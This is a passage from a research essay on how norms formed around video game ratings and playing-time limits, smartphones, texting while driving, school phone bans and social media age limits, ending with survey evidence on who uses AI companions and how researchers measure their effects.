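The tests measured only how shops behaved, not what children played. Although shops had become far stricter by 2006, 23% of children named an M-rated game among their favourites that year, compared with about 24% in 2000. Many had their parents' permission. In the FTC's 2006 survey, 40% of parents who knew the ratings said they at least sometimes let a child under 17 play M-rated games, while 57% of children said they were allowed to. More parents were using the ratings, however, and the share who did so most or all of the time rose from 22% in 2000 to 61% in 2006. *No News is Good News When It Comes to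 Appropriate Video Games* (Vance, 2025) reports that 77% of parents in the ESRB's latest survey said they checked the rating every time or most of the time. Vance is the ESRB's president, and parents may overstate how often they check ratings when a ratings board asks them.

California tried to make the rule law by restricting sales and rentals of violent games to minors. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down on 27 June 2011 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, holding that games have the same constitutional protection as books, plays and films. The majority found no tradition of "specially restricting children's access to depictions of violence", and noted that people had once blamed dime novels and radio dramas for corrupting the young. It also rejected California's argument that games were different because the player takes part, a point Driessen had made in 1976. By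 then shops were refusing 87% of the FTC's young shoppers, though no law required it.

But the rule depended on a cashier to enforce it. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) found that the websites of all six retailers it examined would sell an M-rated game to someone paying with a gift card, which a child could buy with cash. The ESRB had not rated most mobile games.

### State limits on hours

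Governments in East and Southeast Asia have tried to limit playing time directly. Thailand imposed a night curfew on online games in 2003. From 2011 until its repeal in 2021, South Korea's "Cinderella law" barred online game companies from serving players under 16 between midnight and early morning. One analysis of self-reported play in South Korea suggested that the law had not reduced playing time, but people are poor at estimating how long they play.

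From November 2019 China required game companies to limit players under 18 to an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to lock them out from ten at night until eight in the morning. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from eight to nine in the evening, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, compared play in China in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the 2019 limits began. They used data on seven billion hours of play from Unity, whose software many developers use to make games. They counted a player as heavy in any week with more than four hours of play a day on six days. The share of heavy players rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, and average weekly play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours. Heavy play rose more over the same weeks in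 several countries without such limits, including Belgium and Sweden, so the limits probably didn't cause the increase. Play also rose after the stricter limits of 2021.

However, the data didn't include players' ages. Tencent, China's biggest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors made up a similar share of Unity's heavy players, the total would have fallen by only a few per cent even if every child in China had stopped playing heavily. Zendle and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat only a twofold change in the odds as meaningful, so their test could have missed such a change. The Tencent figure dates from after the first limits, so minors' share may have been larger before, but it would have had to be very large for the test to detect the change.

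Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate children from adults, but think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. Their data support only the weaker conclusion that the limits did not visibly reduce overall play in this part of the market. Unity's customers are mostly small developers, who may have found it hard to check ages. Tencent says it enforced the limits, so children may have played its games less and other games more.

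Children could also borrow an adult's account, a known loophole. It is unclear how many did, but each would have needed an adult who didn't mind or didn't notice. A state can make companies enforce a limit without persuading parents that it is right, and time limits for minors on chatbots would face the same difficulty.

### Disorder or pastime

Doctors have not agreed on a limit on hours either. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study. In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) included gaming disorder in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). The WHO's definition sets no limit on hours and applies when a person has lost control over gaming, gives it priority over other parts of life and continues despite the harm. This must seriously impair the person's life, normally for at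 least a year.

Researchers disagree strongly about the diagnosis of gaming disorder. Supporters regard it as a common behavioural addiction linked to isolation, mental illness and low life satisfaction, and so as a major public health problem. Opponents think the questionnaires behind such claims greatly overcount sufferers, and that heavy play is often a way of coping with another problem, such as depression. Some call the concern another technology panic. Both sides can accept that some people play ruinously, but they disagree about how many there are and whether the games are the cause. A survey that finds heavy players unhappier than others can't show whether the games caused it.

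Interview research that Zendle and colleagues cite suggests why hours alone are a poor guide to disordered gaming. Players who felt disordered said gaming interfered with what they wanted from life, while serious competitive players, who also played long hours, had made it part of their lives. Researchers also disagree on what counts as heavy play. One study set the threshold at two hours a day and another at more than thirty hours a week.

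The best evidence on playing time and well-being uses publishers' records rather than players' own estimates of how long they play. Matti Vuorre, Andrew Przybylski and colleagues (2022) obtained six weeks of records for 38,935 players from seven game publishers and asked the players about their well-being three times. They found little or no evidence that playing more made people feel better or worse. People's reasons for playing seemed to matter more. Following the same people over time makes this stronger evidence than a single survey, but the players were volunteers, and an average effect near zero could hide serious harm to a small minority. The study is good evidence against telling every adult to play less, but it is little help in judging the effects on a child who plays until three in the morning.

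American parents seem to have reached a similar view on their own. In Marist Poll's *Parents and Video Games, July 2025* (2025), a survey conducted that June, 15% of parents said games had a mostly negative effect on their children, and 48% said mostly positive. Even so, 66% set a daily time limit. When asked for their main concern about games, 13% of parents chose violent or inappropriate content, fewer than chose online safety (20%) or lack of outdoor activity (18%).

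### The four dates

Two norms have developed so far. One is that shops should not sell mature-rated games to unaccompanied children and that parents should check the ratings. The other is that parents should limit how long children play. The starting date is an estimate. Arcades and early consoles had probably reached a quarter of American children by about 1982, but a quarter of homes had a console only in the later 1980s, and counting from then would shorten every duration by about six years.

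| Date | Ratings | Years since mass reach | Time limits | Years since mass reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass reach | about 1982 | 0 | about 1982 | 0 |
| First rule | 1993 | 11 | 1990 or earlier | 8 or fewer |
| Majority agreement | 2006 at the latest | 24 or fewer | 2025 at the latest | 43 or fewer |
| Settled practice | about 2006 to 2008 | 24 to 26 | not clearly by 2026 | 44 or more |

The evidence for the ratings column is much better than for any of the earlier cases. Its last entry is for shops. By early 2006 most of them refused to sell children games rated for older players, and by 2008 four in five did. That was 13 to 15 years after the first age labels in 1993, and retailers took ten of those years to promise it.

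The first rule on playing time is harder to date. Marshfield's 1982 ban was partly about how much children played, but it set no time limit that a family could follow. The 1990 entry is the American Academy of Pediatrics' limit on television, which parents could easily extend to games played on the same set.

In 2025, two-thirds of parents told Marist that they set a daily limit, but the survey didn't ask how long the limit was or whether children kept to it. Parents also tend to describe themselves as stricter than their children say they are. In 2006, 85% of parents told the FTC that they restricted which games their children played, while 65% of children said their parents did. In the ESRB's 2025 survey, parents named keeping children from playing too long as their second-biggest difficulty with games, after knowing whom their children were talking to online.

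## Smartphones and social media, 2007 to 2026

Apple put the first iPhone on sale in June 2007. Within about a decade most Americans carried a device that worked as a telephone, a television and a games console, and the old arguments about those media returned all at once. People settled some of them much faster than others. Nearly everyone agreed within about three years that drivers shouldn't text. Schools banned phones, lifted the bans, and then banned phones again. The first national trial of a social media age limit that companies have to enforce began only in December 2025.

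Pew Research Center's surveys give the share of Americans with a smartphone.

| Year | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35% | 23% |
| 2012 | 45% | 37% |
| 2015 | 67% | 73% |
| 2018 | 77% | 95% |
| 2021 | 85% | not asked |
| 2024 | 91% | 95% |

Teenagers started behind adults but had overtaken them by 2015. Mobile phones of all kinds spread even faster worldwide. According to Greenfield (2019), in *Communication Technologies and Social Transformation*, subscriptions were equivalent to about 6% of the world's population in 1998 and 96.8% in 2015, though some people hold more than one subscription.

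### Manners, stated and practised

By 2014 Americans had a fairly detailed etiquette for phones. In Rainie and Zickuhr's survey, 77% of adults thought it was generally OK to use a cellphone while walking down the street and 75% on public transport. Only 38% accepted it in a restaurant and 5% in a meeting. But 89% of cellphone owners had used their phone at the last social gathering they attended, including 98% of those under 30.

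Some of this phone use was less rude than it might seem. When Pew asked people why they had used their phone, 45% said they had posted a picture or video of the gathering, and 38% had looked up something they thought would interest the group. Only 16% said they had lost interest in what the group was doing. A bystander can't easily tell these reasons apart, which makes it awkward to object. People also judged their own phone use more kindly than other people's. While 82% of adults thought phones hurt the conversation at gatherings at least occasionally, only 25% of owners thought their own phone took any of their attention away from the group.

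YouGov's *Screen Time* (2025) reports a July 2025 poll of 1,148 American adults that asked nearly the same questions about manners.

| Setting | Pew 2014: OK | Pew 2014: not OK | YouGov 2025: acceptable | YouGov 2025: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family dinner | 12% | 88% | 19% | 71% |
| Meeting | 5% | 94% | 13% | 76% |
| Cinema | 5% | 95% | 17% | 74% |
| Religious service | 4% | 96% | 10% | 81% |

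Manners seem to have loosened a little since 2014, when 88% of respondents opposed phones at family dinner. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 79% still did, leaving out the roughly one in ten who chose "not sure". The polls are only roughly comparable, because YouGov offered that option and drew its respondents from a panel that people sign up for.

In the 2025 poll, 88% of people aged 65 and over found a phone at family dinner unacceptable, compared with 54% of those under 30. If young adults keep their views as they age, the rule will slowly weaken as they replace older generations. They may equally become stricter once they have children, and we can't tell which from a single poll.

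The closest later measure of behaviour is the Arizona study of parents' phone use at meals. It didn't cover gatherings in general, so it can't show whether behaviour has improved or worsened since 2014.

### Texting at the wheel

Using a phone while driving is more serious than using one at dinner because it can kill people. In 1997 Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drivers were about four times as likely to crash while using a cellphone. New York banned hand-held calls by drivers in 2001, and Britain did so in 2003. Washington passed the first American state law against texting while driving in May 2007. By 2023, when Missouri extended its ban from young drivers to everyone, every state except Montana had such a law. By 2025 about thirty states had banned drivers from holding a phone at all.

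In autumn 2009, nine in ten American adults already thought texting while driving should be illegal, according to a New York Times and CBS News poll.

Drivers' behaviour has followed less closely. In a 2019 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by the American motoring association, 96% of drivers said that typing on a hand-held phone while driving was very or extremely dangerous. Yet 29% admitted having done it in the previous month, and 39% had read a message. Phone use at the dinner table shows the same mismatch between opinion and behaviour, but most drivers do seem to follow the rule, at least for typing.

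Surveys rely on drivers' honesty, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also sends people to watch drivers at intersections. From 2009 to the early 2020s, the share holding a phone to the ear fell from about 5% to about 2%, while the share visibly typing on or otherwise handling a device rose from 0.6% to about 3%. Much of the change probably came from people texting instead of calling, which the laws didn't prevent.

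Evidence on whether texting bans reduce crashes is mixed. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund, compared collision claims before and after bans in four states and reported in 2010 that claims had not fallen. It suggested that drivers might be lowering their phones to hide them, and so taking their eyes further off the road. In 2013 the economists Rahi Abouk and Scott Adams found that bans reduced fatal crashes involving a lone driver, but the effect faded within months. A year later Alva Ferdinand and colleagues associated bans with a 3% drop in traffic deaths where police could stop a driver for texting alone. In some states police could fine a texting driver only if they had stopped the car for another offence, which made the law nearly unenforceable. These studies suggest that a ban saves some lives if drivers expect the police to enforce it.

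### Phones in class

Schools had rules about portable devices before most pupils owned one. In the late 1980s several American states banned pagers from schools because officials associated them with drug dealing, and many schools later applied similar rules to phones. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, about 91% of American public schools prohibited non-academic phone use in 2009–10, but the share had fallen to 66% by 2015–16. Parents wanted to be able to reach their children, and many teachers hoped to use phones in lessons. New York City lifted its ban in 2015, partly for the parents' sake.

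The reversal started in France, which in 2018 banned phones throughout the school day for pupils up to about 15. In 2023 Florida became the first American state to require a ban during lessons, and by autumn 2025 about 35 states restricted phones in schools by law or policy. UNESCO, the UN education agency, counted 79 education systems with a ban at the end of 2024, or 40% of those it tracks. Brazil adopted a ban in January 2025, and South Korea's took effect in March 2026.

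Most American adults support banning phones during class in middle and high schools. Pew found 68% in favour in autumn 2024 and 74% in mid-2025. Only 44% wanted a ban for the whole school day.

It is harder to say what the bans achieve.

- In England, Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) compared exam results in 91 schools before and after they banned phones. Results improved by about 6% of a standard deviation, which is small, and by about 14% for the weakest pupils. The strongest pupils gained nothing. A later study of Swedish schools, using a similar method, found no effect.
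- In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson (2024) found less bullying after schools introduced bans, and among girls better grades and fewer visits to specialists for psychological problems.
- In Florida, David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban in one large school district, especially among Black pupils. Test scores improved slightly in the second year.
- In India, Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 college students, some of whom had to hand in their phones before class. Their grades rose by about 9% of a standard deviation, again with the largest gains among weaker students.

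The Indian trial is the strongest of these because the participants who gave up their phones were chosen at random. But they were all college students, so the trial is weak evidence about thirteen-year-olds.

The most useful study of the health effects is by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025), who compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools with strict or permissive phone policies. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day, but not noticeably less over the whole week, and their mental wellbeing was no better. The study compared schools at a single point in time, so the strict schools may have been different to begin with. Still, it suggests that pupils make up the lost time at home, so schools probably can't reduce a child's total use by much without the parents' help.

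### Does social media harm adolescents?

Researchers agree that drivers who text crash more and that pupils on their phones miss parts of the lesson, but they disagree about whether social media makes teenagers mentally ill. Much of the case for an age limit on social media depends on the claim that it does.

The psychologist Jean Twenge brought the claim that smartphones harm teenagers' mental health to a wide audience in 2017 with her book *iGen* and an article in *The Atlantic*. She pointed out that depression and loneliness among American teenagers began to rise around 2012, when about half of Americans had a smartphone. In the US government's survey of high school students, the share of girls who had felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, then fell to 53% in 2023. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed the argument in *The Anxious Generation*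 (2024). He argued that childhood moved from outdoor play to phones between 2010 and 2015, which reduced children's sleep, attention and time with friends, and that social media harmed girls most because they constantly compared themselves with others.

Orben and Andrew Przybylski measured the size of the link in 2019, using survey data on 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Such data can be analysed in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions researchers use and what they control for, and researchers may be tempted to report an analysis that gives a striking result. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of these analyses and looked at the typical result. Digital technology use was associated with lower wellbeing, but it accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation between adolescents, and the association was only slightly more negative than the one for regularly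 eating potatoes.

Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues replied that the potato comparison was misleading because averaging social media with television and games, and girls with boys, hides a stronger link between heavy social media use and depression in girls. The criticism is fair, and Orben's own later work partly supports it. Her 2022 study with Przybylski and colleagues followed more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21. Heavier social media use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, and for both sexes at 19, but not at most other ages.

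Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and had found no effects, small ones or mixed ones. She thinks that troubled teenagers often turn to social media, which would produce the same correlation. She also named other possible causes of distress among young Americans, such as guns, opioids and the economic hardship after the 2008 crisis. Haidt answers that causes peculiar to the United States can't explain why mental health worsened at about the same time in several other countries. Orben had already treated Twenge's claim as an example of how people link a new technology to a trend that worries them. That is a reason to check the claim carefully, but not evidence that it is false.

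Newer studies have not ended the dispute. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues reported on nearly 12,000 American children followed from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use later. This counts against Odgers's explanation for that age group. Later that year a University of Manchester team published a study of about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression a year later.

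Experiments can test whether social media use affects mood, rather than mood affecting use. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Those who stayed away reported feeling happier and less anxious and depressed, by about 6% of a standard deviation for Facebook and 4% for Instagram. These effects are small, and the participants were adults.

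A deeper problem with nearly all of this evidence is that it compares individuals, so it could miss harm that social media does by changing how a whole class or town spends its time. A girl who never opens Instagram may suffer too, because her friends are at home looking at it, and comparing her with a heavy user would then show little. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) avoided this problem by comparing whole colleges. Facebook reached American campuses at different dates from 2004, and students' mental health worsened after it arrived, by about 8.5% of a standard deviation. This effect is modest, but larger than most estimates for individuals. The study covers only college students and an early version of Facebook, before algorithms chose what people saw.

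The evidence so far supports a small average harm, probably larger for some girls in early adolescence. It doesn't show that phones caused most of the rise in teenage distress. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies similarly concluded that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

### The collective trap

People who dislike a medium can normally stop using it, and many would like to use their phones less. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 53% of American adults wanted to cut their screen time, 36% had tried in the past year and 17% had ever used an app to help. Social media is hard to cut back on partly because other people use it.

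The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually conclude from these figures alone that the apps are worth a lot to their users.

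Bursztyn and colleagues then asked about an offer in which the other students at the university would deactivate their accounts too. The average user was now willing to pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Students without an account would have paid more, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers told them they might carry out some of these choices.

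The two sets of figures are consistent. A student who leaves alone needs compensation because she misses the jokes, invitations and gossip, but if everyone leaves, there is nothing to miss and she gets her evenings back. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the product existed, even though each of them was acting sensibly by staying. The researchers call this situation a collective trap.

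The amounts cover only four weeks, and a student might tire of a world without TikTok after six months. People also find it hard to put a price on something they have never experienced, and no university has taken all its students off TikTok. The sign of the figures therefore matters more than their size, and it doesn't depend on the dispute over mental illness, since people can resent an obligation that does them no clinical harm.

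Social norms, in Bicchieri's sense, are good at solving this kind of trap. Some American parents have deliberately tried to create such a norm. Families who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge promise not to give a child a smartphone before eighth grade, at about 13 or 14, and the pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same school grade have signed. Haidt proposes four norms for whole communities: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play. He argues for them largely because he thinks parents cannot hold out alone. Laws can also get everyone to change at once, though more bluntly.

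### An age limit for social media

The unofficial minimum age of 13 for social media in the United States comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires websites to get parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Most social networks avoided this requirement by barring younger children, and checked ages by asking for a date of birth, which children quickly learned to lie about. In a 2021 survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity, 38% of children aged 8 to 12 had used social media. The same age limit on AI chatbots has been no more effective. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

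In March 2023, Utah passed the first state law requiring parental consent for minors' social media accounts. Federal judges then blocked similar laws in Arkansas and Ohio on free speech grounds, which had also defeated California's law on violent video games.

Australia went further in November 2024, when its parliament required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It punishes companies but not children or parents, and it covers only accounts, so a twelve-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. A YouGov poll shortly before the vote put public support at 77%.

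eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reported in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. The law seemed to work at first, but because one child can have several accounts, the number doesn't show how many children lost all of theirs.

The regulator's own survey, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), is a better guide. It covers 803 children aged 10 to 15, who answered questions just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026.

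| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parent unaware that the child used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Child agrees that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child agrees that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
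| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |

About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the law still had one afterwards. Most had kept it without much effort. Half of those with accounts said the platform had not yet asked their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% had been through an age check that got their age wrong. Only 7% mentioned a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and 11% had help from a parent. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* adds that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

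Children's wellbeing hardly changed, and 65.4% thought the law had made no difference to them. The children were using social media about as often as before, so these results are not evidence that it is harmless.

In the table, the share of children who thought that most of their peers used social media fell by eleven points, while actual use fell by about four. Parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, in particular, felt less pressure to go along with other families. If a norm depends on what people expect others to do, it would first appear in changes like these. However, the survey had no comparison group outside Australia, news coverage may have temporarily affected the answers, and three-quarters of the children still believed, correctly, that most people their age used social media.

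The rise in unaware parents is evidence to the contrary, because parents can't limit what they don't know about. The rise occurred only among parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds, and some of those children may have started to hide what they do.

Later studies also found low compliance. *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact* (Pandey, June 2026) describes a *British Medical Journal* study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85% of under-16s were still using social media. *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (Xinhua, 2026) covers a July survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, and they spent about as long on social media each day as a similar group had in February 2024. The sample is small, but the result agrees with those of larger studies.

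Experts whom Pandey cites think the policy should be judged over years, since its main aim is to change the habits of children who haven't yet joined social media. This is reasonable, because a fifteen-year-old with four years of messages on Snapchat has much more to lose than a ten-year-old who has never had an account. Habits would change as these younger children replace today's teenagers, but the policy will fail in this aim if ten-year-olds can still open an account in two minutes.

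Other governments are acting before the results are in. In July 2026 the news agency AFP counted more than 20 countries with measures proposed or adopted, five of them already in force, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Since March, Brazil has required platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to their parents' accounts. Tusing (2026), in *UAE bans social media for under-15s*, reports that the United Arab Emirates announced restrictions for under-15s in June, and ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026) reports that Britain announced plans to ban under-16s from social media. But Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that governments more often regulate how platforms are designed than impose complete bans.

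California is a good example of that preference. Its bill AB 1709 began as a ban on accounts for under-16s, but EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, worked with legislators to turn it into a limit on design. The Assembly gave its final approval on 31 August 2026 by 78 votes to none, and the governor signed the bill on 10 September. The text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), forbids platforms to offer users under 16 an "addictive feature", meaning autoplay or a feed that picks posts using what the platform knows about the user. Under-16s may still have accounts that show posts from people they follow. Platforms must verify a user's age before switching on these features, and knowing violations carry penalties of up to $50,000 for each child affected. An earlier California law restricted such feeds for all minors but let parents consent to them, an exception AB 1709 does not allow for under-16s.

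The bill was rewritten so hastily that its preamble still contains a defense of "a minimum age requirement for social media use". The timing probably helped the bill. A week before it passed, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed its products to keep young users hooked, according to Reuters' *Factbox-From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access* (2026). KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that Meta accepted similar changes to its products as part of the settlement.

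A design rule lets children stay on social media, so it leaves the collective trap in place. But children have less reason to evade it than a ban on accounts. A child might lie about her age to keep getting her friends' messages but not bother to do so to get autoplay back.

### The four dates

For driving, mass reach refers to texting among American adults. For schools, it refers to smartphones among American teenagers. For the age limit, it refers to social networking among American teenagers, because more than half of those online already had a profile in late 2006. Numbers in brackets are years since mass reach.

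| Date | No texting at the wheel | No phones in class | No social media before a set age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass reach | about 2006 | about 2011 | about 2006 |
| First rule | 2007 (1) | 2009 or earlier (2 or more before) | 1998 for age 13 (8 before); 2024 for age 16 (18) |
| Majority agreement | 2009 (3) | 2024 at the latest (13 or fewer) | 2024 at the latest (18 or fewer) |
| Settled practice | 2019 at the latest (13 or fewer) | not by 2026 (more than 15) | not by 2026 (more than 20) |

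The entry for settled driving practice is generous, because it treats the rule as settled once most drivers said they hadn't typed at the wheel in the past month and almost nobody defended doing so, even though millions still did it. Starting the count with ordinary cellphones would add about seven years to that column.

The school rule is the only one of the three that people adopted, dropped and adopted again. In 2010, when nine schools in ten had a ban, it would have seemed settled. Pew's polls suggest that the ban on phones in lessons is close to settled again, but people don't agree about breaks and lunch.

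The last column mixes countries, because the support for a limit at 16 comes from Australia. A majority there supported the limit before it took effect, and two-thirds of parents still backed it in the spring of 2026, about the same share as before, but it is not widely obeyed. eSafety plans to keep questioning the children until the end of 2027, when those who were ten at the start will be twelve, four years below the legal age.

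## AI companions: who uses them and what it does to them

Novels, radio serials and television programmes offered the same words to everyone, whereas a chatbot responds to what one person has just said. Unlike a friend on the telephone, it is available at any hour and does not get bored.

People began confiding in chatbots long before the technology was good. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's sentences back into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. In 2017 the company Luka launched Replika, an app marketed as a friend. Character.AI, where people talk to invented personalities, opened to the public in 2022, and ChatGPT followed at the end of that year. People who want company from AI now usually turn to general chatbots.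 *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that among American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

In the 1950s Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" for the one-sided intimacy that audiences felt with radio and television performers. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *How AI Companionship Develops* that AI companions, unlike those performers, can talk back. Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 users for *Interpersonalized Affordances* and traced the appeal to four qualities: the companion is always available, remembers, adapts to the user and responds to what they say. One interviewee turned to a companion at night because they couldn't tell an asthma attack from an anxiety attack and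 had no friend to call. Eom and Renner found their interviewees on Reddit forums about AI companions, so the sample probably leaves out people who tried one and lost interest.

A companion's maker can also change it overnight. In February 2023 Luka abruptly removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users reacted as if they had lost a partner. By contrast, Goethe's 1787 revision of *Werther* left the copies people already owned unchanged. Because companions can change this way, the results of a trial of one version may not apply to the next.

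### Counting the users

Estimates of how many people use AI companions range from about one in twenty to four in five, mostly because surveys count different things. In 2025 the charity Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. *1 in 3 Teens Are Using AI Companions for Social Interaction* (Gallagher, 2025), which reports the results, describes AI companions as platforms designed to provide companionship, with conversations that feel personal. A third of the teenagers who used companions had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person (Malay Mail, 2025). The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) give more figures from the survey.

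Common Sense Media's census of October 2026 asked 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 about AI chatbots of any kind. The pollster Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Исследование* (2026), from the Russian news site Век, gives the sample size as 15,925, and Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports the results. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 American adults who use the internet for the Elon survey, according to Rainie and Husser's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026).

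| People asked | What counted as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 13–17, 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | nearly 75% | Malay Mail |
| Same | Uses one at least a few times a month | just over 50% | AIBM |
| Same | Social interaction or relationships | about 33% | Gallagher |
| Same | Emotional or mental health support | 12% | *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* |
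| Americans aged 13–17, 2026 | Ever used AI in free time | 77% | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| People aged 15–22 in 16 countries, 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% | Gault |
| American adult internet users, 2026 | Any of seven social or personal purposes in six months | 27% | Rainie and Husser |
| Same | Companionship when lonely | about 5% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |

The first four rows describe the same teenagers. Nearly three-quarters had tried a companion, but only about one in eight used one for emotional support. In Britain, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had "interacted with" an AI companion, which could mean a single conversation.

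The Elon figure of 27% is also broad because the seven qualifying purposes include amusing oneself, which was the most common, as well as asking for advice on personal matters, romantic chat and talking through feelings. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a limerick in March would count as a companion user in May. Only 20% of the companion users ticked "when I'm feeling lonely", which gives the 5% in the table, but 38% of them agreed that "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". People seem to agree with a description of themselves more readily than they pick it from a list.

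*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. This figure is smaller than the earlier ones, but they can all be true if many people occasionally look to a chatbot for company and few do it often.

Under any of the broader definitions, AI companions had reached a quarter of American teenagers by 2025. They had reached a quarter of American adults by May 2026 if use for amusement counts, but far fewer than a quarter if only use to relieve loneliness counts. Rainie and Husser classed 38% of adults aged 30 to 49 as companion users, compared with 36% of those under 30 and 14% of those over 64.

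In the October 2026 census, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. Among those who had used AI the previous day, both tweens and teenagers had spent about an hour on it. But only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed it "a lot", and the Youth AI Safety Institute reports that no other kind of screen media had such a wide gap between use and enjoyment. When asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of tweens chose YouTube.

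Supreet Mann, Common Sense Media's director of research, suggests that children may think of AI as a tool, like a word processor, or may have mixed feelings about it. The first explanation seems likelier, since the census covered AI in general and much of that use must be homework and looking things up. The census therefore can't show whether children who use AI as a friend enjoy it. In Gallup's survey, though, young people who used AI as a companion gave the relationship a middling rating in most countries. Almost half of the Australians among them rated it highly, compared with 12% of the Poles.

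### What "healthy" could mean here

Debates about television were mostly about how long people watched and what they watched. Neither is a good way to judge the use of AI companions. Spending an hour with a companion to rehearse a difficult conversation with one's father differs from spending an hour with it to avoid him, and a rating board can't review a conversation before it happens.

Researchers have mostly used four other measures: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", which means compulsive use with bad consequences. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used all four in a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned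 each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

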